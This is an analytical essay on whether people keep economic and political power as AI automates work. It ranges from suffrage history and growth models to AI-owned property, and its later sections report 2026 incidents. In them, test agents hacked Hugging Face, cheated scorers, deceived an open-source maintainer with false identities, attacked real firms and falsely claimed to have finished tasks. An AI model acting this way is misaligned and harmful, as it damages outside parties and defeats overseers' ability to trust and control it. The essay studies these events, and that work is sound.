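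The British record fits their account fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced reform in 1831, said his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The resulting Act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. Riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the next Act, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. A further Act in 1884 doubled that number. Taxes then rose, and the share of ten-year-olds in school went from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

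Grey was trying to win over opponents of reform, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger. The 1867 Act is evidence against one rival explanation, that parties extended the vote to win elections. The Conservatives who passed it added far more voters in the towns, where they were weak, than in the countryside, and they lost the next election. Another explanation is that elites came to think their monopoly on power was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before most countries acted on them. But they accept that changing values, rather than fear, were probably the main reason British women got the vote, since the suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution.

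Workers would lose their leverage if the rich had machines to do the work and put down any uprising. In the model, *R* would then fall towards zero, revolt would never be worthwhile, and people without the vote would receive neither money nor power.

It is less clear what happens to people who already have the vote, because the model assumes that nobody can take it away. Elites have sometimes taken it away. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999) drops the assumption and argues that elites have a reason to overthrow democracies that redistribute wealth, particularly in very unequal societies. Voters who could no longer threaten anyone would have to rely on laws, habits and other people's sense of justice to keep the vote, and this theory doesn't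 explain how strong those are.

### How much two precedents prove

Humans have been through two transformations comparable in size to the one AI might bring, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and stayed in control both times. Two cases offer only limited reassurance that they would do so again.

A standard way to put a number on it is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that each transformation has the same unknown chance *p* of ending human control, and that before looking at history we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. (This is a uniform prior.) After *n* transformations, *s* of which ended human control, the probability that the next one will do so is

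(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After two transformations without a loss, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or one in four, that the next one will cause a loss. With no precedents, the probability would be one in two. It would take 98 transformations without a loss to bring it down to 1%.

The one-in-four figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the risk from AI, because it depends heavily on the uniform prior, which gives loss of control even odds before any history is considered. If somebody started at 10%, and held that view about as firmly as ten observations would justify, the two precedents would lower their estimate only to about 8% (1/12).

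A more basic problem is that the rule treats all transformations as the same kind of event. Ploughs and steam engines could not make decisions, and the disagreement is about what happens when machines can. Because no earlier transformation involved such machines, history provides very little evidence that this one would be safe, or that it would end in disaster.

History shows that an economic transformation on this scale can happen without humans losing control, so the size of the change can't be what makes AI dangerous. Garfinkel used these cases to ask whether early action could have shaped the outcome, and needed them to establish only this point.

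The history of the Industrial Revolution supports a forecast that AI will take power from some people and give it to others far better than it supports a forecast that humanity as a whole will lose control or keep it. Skilled workers lost their livelihoods within about fifteen years of being better off than ever, and the country's richest families lost their dominance but kept their estates. The workers who recovered took several decades to do so, and during that time employers still had to hire them and governments still had reason to fear them.

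## Whether people keep power when production no longer needs their work

Workers could lose their leverage over employers and governments if AI lets machines do nearly everything that people now do for pay. Whether that happens depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production, such as machines, can replace another, such as human work. Even if machines did replace human work, people might keep power by owning the machines or by electing a government that taxes them.

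### A worked example

Suppose that an economy produces everything from human work, L, and machines, M:

output = [0.6·L^ρ + 0.4·M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. If employers pay workers what an extra unit of their work adds to output, workers receive 60% of output, a fraction called the labour share. Suppose AI then multiplies the machines by 100, while people do as much work as before.

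With an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), people and machines complement each other, rather like drivers and lorries. Output becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.4/100), or about 1.66, and even an infinite number of machines would raise it only to 1.67. That rise of two-thirds is still roughly equal to the growth in British output per worker between 1770 and 1860. Human work is the scarce input, so the labour share rises to 99%.

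With an elasticity of 2 (ρ = 0.5), machines can replace people much more easily. Output becomes (0.6 + 0.4 × 10)², or about 21, and the labour share falls to 0.6/4.6, or 13%. The wage still rises 4.6-fold, because 13% of 21 is far more than 60% of 1.

AI may also make people better at their jobs. If it multiplies the machines and also makes each worker 100 times as productive, output reaches 100 and the labour share stays at 60%.

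The table adds a case in which machines and people are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1). The last column gives the output the economy would lose if everyone stopped working.

| After machines grow 100-fold | Output | Labour share | Wage, compared with before | Loss from a general strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.66 | 99% | 2.7 times | 100% |
| Elasticity 2 | 21.2 | 13% | 4.6 times | 24% |
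| Perfect substitutes | 40.6 | 1.5% | unchanged | 1.5% |
| Elasticity 2, with workers also 100 times as productive | 100 | 60% | 100 times | 84% |

An economic transformation can therefore happen with or without a fall in the labour share, and a fall doesn't have to make workers poorer. But a fall does weaken their bargaining position. With an elasticity of 2, a general strike would have cut the original economy's output by 84%. After the machines multiply, a strike would cut output by only 24%, even though workers earn 4.6 times as much as before.

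### Whether the last human tasks disappear

Some economists think the real economy is closer to the first row. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model it as a large set of essential tasks. A machine can completely replace a person at a given task, but doing more of one task barely makes up for a shortage of another, so they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. The tasks that still need people are "weak links" that limit total output. If AI became infinitely productive at half of the work people now do for pay, which accounts for about a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than 20%.

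In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's long-run share of income depends on whether people are still needed for the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do every task, all income goes to the owners of capital and growth explodes. If people must always do even 3% of the tasks, capital's share falls to zero and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which the model assumes is 0.5% a year. In an intermediate case, the fraction of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and capital's share settles at a little over a third.

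An observer might not be able to tell which of these futures was coming. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth looks the same in all three cases until 2075, and by then it is only about 2.5% a year. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

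The dates are uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". A reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts that automation will come sooner and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Slow growth wouldn't guarantee safety. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner while delaying the benefits, because damage to one link can do great harm. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system.

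In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers what happens if no weak link lasts. He assumes that enough computing power can eventually do every kind of useful work, including physical work through computer-controlled machines, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. The number of human workers can't keep pace with computing power, so AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

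If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually follows a very simple rule:

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everybody's work, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. This resembles the perfect-substitutes row of the table. The labour share is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, which puts eight billion brains below 10²⁸, and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. That is a long way off, since his figure for the world's present computing capacity, 10²¹, equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains.

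In this economy, nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could make themselves better off by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce.

The proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in an AI-free zone would also need land and energy, and AI businesses might outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become unable to afford necessities in this way. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of such inputs. He worries more about the transition. If computing power is plentiful and new AI methods arrive suddenly, workers could lose a large part of their income as soon as a method can do their last remaining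 task.

His title refers to more than pay. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes, "we would not be missed". His examples of bottleneck work include policing and national security. If AI can do that work, a government no longer depends on officers who might refuse an order, and this probably matters more for control than any change in wages.

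Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which production needs both physical equipment and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. As long as some essential tasks require human thought, workers keep a stable share of income in the long run. Once no essential tasks require it, their share goes to zero. AI software's share eventually goes to zero too, because its owners can copy it until they run out of machines to run it on. Chips and robots are then the scarce input, and whoever owns them receives nearly all the income.

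They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Such AI can replace human labour by definition, but AI that meets only Karnofsky's rough definition might not be able to.

Workers also matter to the economy because they save. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, argue that part of the money for new machines may at first come from savings out of wages, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can undermine its own funding. "Breakaway" is their term for the point at which machines generate enough income to fund further automation. After that, investors can do without workers' savings as well as their work. In their model, total labour income can shrink while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises, so healthy wage figures wouldn't prove that the economy still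 needed most people.

### The evidence from jobs so far

The present labour market looks nothing like the one in Restrepo's model. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

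The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. But the gap has widened steadily since the three researchers first reported it in August 2025.

Other economists doubt that AI caused the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment as a whole but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

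Remote work is harder to dismiss as a rival explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Fortune reports that early-career workers' share of new hires had fallen to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

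But the jobs exposed to AI are largely the same jobs that people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler considered AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five points in the junior share of hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. The timing also fits remote work better. Junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out.

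This doesn't settle the matter, because Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025 and the gap in the payroll records has kept widening since. Remote work and AI could also reinforce each other, since a task that someone already does entirely on a computer is easier to hand to an AI system.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the evidence would cover only a small group of workers at an early stage. It would show that firms can do without some junior staff, which is consistent with every model above, including those in which people keep most of the income forever. It would not show whether the last essential tasks will need people.

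### Whether owners would stay in charge

People might keep control as shareholders even if nobody needs their work. They own nearly all of the world's companies, directly or through funds and governments. The law entitles shareholders to the profits and usually lets them choose the directors. An AI system that did all of a company's work would not own any of the company, and people would live on the profits from the machines' work.

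*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this arrangement would break down in a competitive economy, even if the change were peaceful and humans owned everything at the start. Its main precedent is the landed aristocracy, whose dominance didn't survive the Industrial Revolution.

Part of the argument is that an economic revolution creates new kinds of capital, which owners of the old kinds don't automatically own. Buying a little of everything is hard because an index fund holds today's large companies, while most of the growth goes to new ones, many of which need little outside money. Investors also can't capture all the value that others create with their capital, because they would have to know how much each borrower could afford to pay, and in a new industry nobody knows that.

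Small losses accumulate. If 1% of human-owned wealth passes to AI systems in every round of investment and never comes back, the human share after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after 69 rounds. Faster growth makes each round shorter, so the human share falls sooner.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if AI systems can keep the wealth that passes to them. When landowners' share of wealth fell, the gains went to industrialists and workers, who were also people. If AI systems can't own anything, a new company's profits go to its human founders and investors, however surprising its success, so people still own the wealth even as it changes hands.

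The post's point about management doesn't have this weakness. Shareholders have little control over companies even now, because managers know far more about the business and each small shareholder has little reason to study it. AI managers could be smarter and faster than human ones, and might run businesses that no shareholder understood. They could take over the important decisions long before humans lost any shares.

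One reader of the post replied that this problem disappears if developers can build AI systems that are both competitive and loyal. Aristocrats had to deal with industrialists and workers who wanted money for themselves. The reader argued that if the aristocrats had owned a certain share of the capital, and the same share of industrialists and workers had been fully dedicated to enriching them, they would probably have kept most of that share.

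This is a good reply. Loyal AI advisers could even give small shareholders more control than they have today, by reading every contract a company signs and explaining which ones matter. But the reply makes the case for ownership depend on alignment, because owning the machines protects people only if the machines, or at least the AI systems that watch them, serve their owners.

The author thinks humans with capital might become much richer even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero, and that human political power would probably outlast human economic power. Another reader pointed out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, which fits this forecast because most of them have money but no longer rule anyone.

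Another reader asked why a very powerful AI that disliked the results of capitalism would leave property rights in place. Shareholders rely on courts and police to enforce their claims, so they depend on whoever controls those institutions.

### Norway and Saudi Arabia

In a modern democracy, people don't need a job to vote, and governments try hard to please retired people even though they do little paid work. But this is weak evidence of what would happen if nobody worked, because working people still staff the state that protects retired people, and most workers expect to retire themselves.

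States that live on oil are a closer comparison. Norway had been a democracy for more than fifty years when an oil company found the Ekofisk field in its waters in 1969. The state taxes oil profits heavily and puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad and owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Parliament decides how much of the fund to spend each year. Norwegians still vote governments out, and they have not lost any political rights because of oil.

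Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when prospectors struck oil there in 1938. Oil has paid for most of the government's budget in most years since, and Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages. The state owns nearly all of Aramco, the national oil company, but Saudis can't vote out the people who control it because the country holds no national elections. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the king kept his powers and, in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, offered money instead of the vote by announcing about $130 billion in new spending.

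In both Norway and Saudi Arabia, the oil formally belongs to the public. Norwegians control the oil money because they already controlled the state when it began to arrive, and the Saudi royal family controls it for the same reason. Judging by these two cases, income that doesn't depend on workers tends to preserve the existing political system. If income from AI has the same effect, people who live in a democracy when AI takes over most work will probably keep their power, while people elsewhere will probably not gain any.

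Norway is an easier test than it seems, however, because its governments have always needed their people. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay tax on their wages, and the army conscripts young men and women. Saudi rulers also depend on human soldiers, and on millions of foreign workers, even though those workers have practically no political influence. Neither country shows what elected politicians would do if machines could do the work of the tax office and the army.

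Oil is also easier to tax because it stays in the country where it is found, while computing equipment and profits can move. Growiec and colleagues warn that governments that tax capital without coordinating with others may drive it abroad, and that in a country behind the technological frontier, the income from AI may go to foreign owners. Voters there could fully control their government and still have no say over the AI systems that run their economy.

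### A few owners

Ownership is already concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. They expect ownership of AI to be even more unequal, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the leading models.

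They compare ways of sharing the proceeds. A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum. Based on their model, they favour funding it from taxes on capital, including chips and robots. A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, could help at first, but its revenue would shrink relative to the economy as software's share of income fell. A consumption tax could work during the transition but would fail if AI systems came to use a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption.

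Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a stake in the machines. Growiec and colleagues say people shouldn't be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

If a government taxed away all income from capital and divided it equally, people would have the same incomes as if it had divided the capital itself equally. But power would be distributed very differently, because under the tax a few people would still own the machines on which everyone's income depended. Growiec and colleagues expect such owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Recipients who did no work would have little to bargain with except their votes. Basic capital gives people a stronger claim, but only to income unless their stakes also carry votes over what the machines do.

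Without effective redistribution, a small group could end up with most of the world's wealth. If its machines also did the policing, the group could end up with most of the power too. This would be oligarchy rather than a loss of human control, as long as the AI systems obeyed their owners.

### AI systems that hold property

Human wealth can pass to AI systems only if they can hold it, which for now the law mostly prevents. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human.

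Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a partial change in which an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court. Humans would own the A-corp and AI systems would run it. The proposal is meant to make it easier to hold someone accountable when an AI agent does harm. Because agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, a court may not be able to work out which one did the harm or who was responsible for that agent. Every official act of an A-corp would carry a digital certificate traceable to the company and its human owners. Courts could also penalize the company by taking its assets.

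Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become well-organised because AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. AI managers would guard their company's resources and give authority only to systems that shared their goals. Companies that failed to do this would waste their assets and go out of business. Each surviving A-corp would pursue a coherent set of goals, generally those of its senior AI managers.

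That may make A-corps easier to punish, but it is a problem for their owners. The human owner has the legal title, while competition rewards managers for keeping the company's resources directed toward the managers' goals. If those goals differ from the owner's, the owner is in the situation that the post on capital ownership describes. Much would depend on whether an owner could dismiss an AI manager in practice.

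Growiec and colleagues consider what might follow if AI systems controlled their own earnings. Companies might allow this under competitive pressure, or AI systems might take control by force or work through human "puppets". If the AI systems continued to respect human property, there would be separate human and AI economies, and the human one would gradually become a negligible part of the total.

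Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems own 1% of all capital and their holdings grow by 20% a year, while human holdings grow by 2%. After about 28 years, AI systems would own more than humans do, even though people would be about 75% richer than at the start and nobody would have taken anything from them. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality among humans might even fall, because the fastest-growing fortunes would no longer belong to humans. In their model, money that goes to AI systems affects domestic inequality in the same way as money that goes to foreigners.

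People could live comfortably in this situation for as long as AI systems respected their property. But both economies would need energy, land and minerals, and Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that a capable enough AI might take what humans own. Their advice on redistribution assumes this doesn't happen.

Governments could ban AI systems from owning anything. This would close the legal route, and it would be much easier before AI systems had acquired property and people had begun to profit from managing it for them. Enforcing the ban would still require courts, tax inspectors and police who answered to people, and Restrepo lists policing among the work that AI eventually learns to do.

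## Whether economically useful AI acts against its instructions

Property law, taxes and loyal advisers protect people only if AI systems do what their owners and the law require. Cotra and Carlsmith expect that many systems won't. They assume that the most powerful AI systems will be agents, and that those agents will pursue goals nobody gave them. Either assumption could be true without the other. Whether AI systems are agents depends largely on what developers choose to build. In the summer of 2026, investigators published unusually detailed evidence about how agents behave when a task goes badly.

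### Whether the AI has to consist of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. AI research consists of tasks such as designing a model, gathering data and testing the result, and developers can automate these tasks one at a time. Drexler expected this to produce a growing range of AI services. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and some would build new services. Each would take on a bounded task with limited time and computing power, deliver a result and stop. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, but none would need a goal beyond its own task.

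A collection of such services could do the work of Karnofsky's science system, so an economic transformation doesn't require the kind of agents that Cotra and Carlsmith fear. But Drexler did not claim that nobody would build such agents, and companies now have an ordinary reason to build them, because they are cheap and don't need every step spelled out.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test ways of training misbehaviour out of AI models. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers who proposed ideas for the same problems earned $150 an hour.

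People delegate to agents even when they distrust them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) investigates a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out that July. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, and Cotra was one of the investigators. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to agents, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. These reading agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and they made errors that METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. METR still judged that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time without them.

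Chen and colleagues' experiment had some of the structure Drexler described. Five agents worked on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, with about 30 minutes of training time for each attempt and at most 48 hours in all, and a separate program scored the results. The experiment's setup imposed these limits, since every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model. The agents, like OpenAI's, had narrow assignments. Unlike a service that can only translate, a general agent stays within its assignment only if it follows instructions or something stops it from leaving.

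### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Under the instructions, no other route would count. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off.

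ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Within hours, they had worked out how to derive the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not installed such a check, but much of what they did next was an attempt to fool it.

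Hundreds of agents worked on altering the target programs, the records of their own actions and the scoring process. One agent sent the others hundreds of assignments. Some looked for clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found working credentials on July 10 and broke in the next day, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running, probably because of an outside process that METR couldn't identify. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

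METR examined why 100 of the agents had joined, using the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Almost all (97) showed interest in the scorer, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for task solutions or records of other agents' work. These numbers are rough because an AI system sorted the agents and the investigators did not check the results closely. But the agents' earlier success at deriving flags also suggests that the scorer was the more common main motive, since they had much less reason to steal answers.

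OpenAI had told the agents to pass the test, so they were mostly using forbidden means to pursue an assigned goal. The exception is that some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. One had a large part of its budget left when other agents urged it to end its run as an experiment, and it agreed after reasoning that its own score was probably lost anyway. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help. One researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this, but METR's inquiry did not cover training.

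Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He thinks AI systems cooperated so well that they could "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". METR's evidence clearly supports the claim about cooperation, since agents did a great deal of work that did not help with their own tasks. It supports the claim about new goals less strongly, because the large joint projects all served to pass the same benchmark.

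The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One noted this, added that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and carried on. A few held back. One refused to join, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But more than 90% of 533 agents already using the message board joined the attack. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

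Only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents were involved, but this is not reassuring, because many of the others may never have found the message board.

### The British tests and Anthropic's review

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own research. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

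In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. In one respect this is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agent set out to deceive people. METR found that OpenAI's agents rarely set out to deceive people, and the clearest examples were misleading descriptions of malicious files.

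AISI had made such behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. These conditions explain much of the behaviour, but some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents believed their targets were real. A second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

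Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six of these runs, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations in total. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

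The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the same company in four runs. Each time its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and each time it continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that everything was a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
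- An unreleased research model, the newest, broke into one company's application and stopped by itself when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic is judging its own product here, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published. Its judgement seems fair for much of what happened, since a model told to attack a simulated network may reach a real one and still believe it is following its instructions. The judgement fits Opus 4.7 less well, because Anthropic says this model carried on after assuming the real company was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

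Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it can do real damage, because most runs probably gave it no opportunity to do any.

AI models also sometimes cheat on impossible assignments in programming, which is work that companies pay for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own figures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

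### From breaking rules to seeking power

Useful AI systems sometimes act against their instructions, and they may do so often when a task is impossible. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack on Hugging Face the first known case of a company losing control of its AI systems so badly. "Losing control" fairly describes OpenAI's position. After heavy agent activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI investigated and erased the messages that agents had been leaving for each other. It restarted its tests on July 7, and by the next evening agents were exchanging messages again.

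But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and Hugging Face expelled the agents within days. (The compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, outside the period that METR examined.)

An agent seeking lasting power, like Cotra's Alex, would also defend that power against anyone who could take it back. The agents in these incidents did little of that. Some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs for the benefit of others, and when Hugging Face revoked their access, some waited for it to come back. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out or deliberately trying to escape, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR studied, an agent disguised some of its actions, but these were small, obvious trials of a method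 for fooling the scorer.

The incidents support parts of the case for expecting an AI takeover that used to rest mainly on reasoning. Carlsmith expects agents to gather resources that are useful for almost any objective, and 66 of the 100 agents in METR's sample were interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Cotra expects a system that pursues reward to eventually interfere with the process that awards it, and OpenAI's agents spent days doing this on a small scale.

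This seems to weaken Grace's argument that systems with short-term goals have less reason to seek power. Each of OpenAI's agents had a limited budget, but some passed their notes to others with more time left, so their joint projects outlasted many of the agents that worked on them. A group of short-lived agents can apparently carry out a longer plan than any one of them could alone.

The agents in these incidents had no aim beyond the test. An agent trying to pass one benchmark has no use for control of a company next year. If training produced agents that pursued high scores on every future task, or the long-term success of their group, they could use the same abilities for something much closer to a takeover. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full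 investigation should answer both questions and could take weeks or months. Without that investigation, we can't tell from the incidents whether later models will have longer-term aims or will only get better at cheating.

The evidence about deception is also less reliable than the evidence about the attack. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for evidence of deception and couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove unpublished information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its text notes otherwise.

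All of these incidents happened in hacking tests, with safeguards off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, and METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. These assessments fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controls outside a model can contain it.

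However, those controls failed for mundane reasons. OpenAI's agents shared a system that did not keep its users apart. Anthropic did not know that its test machines were online. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Three organisations that specialise in AI all got control wrong within a few months, so Narayanan and Kapoor now seem too confident in remarking that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

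### Whether developers can train the misbehaviour out

Misbehaviour in tests would matter less if developers could reliably correct it before release. Chen and colleagues tried to correct ten kinds, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each kind, their agents proposed training methods and applied them to a small open model with at most about 7 billion parameters.

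They measured success by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each problem using the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy part. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

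For all ten problems, the top method improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never been shown. These methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every case.

On all seven problems for which 28 human safety researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

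Another trial was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, only 2,400 examples had brought it to 65% on an audit covering all ten problems. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This suggests that a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a somewhat stronger one, at least on known faults.

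The Hugging Face attack would be much harder to repair in this way. It involved more than a thousand interacting agents over several days, while Chen and colleagues' methods each needed about half an hour of training and a fixed set of tests. They expect faults that appear only in long tasks to take longer to study, which might make alignment improve more slowly than capability. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other work.

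The agents doing the repairs sometimes cheated too. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but a few agents had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these cases.

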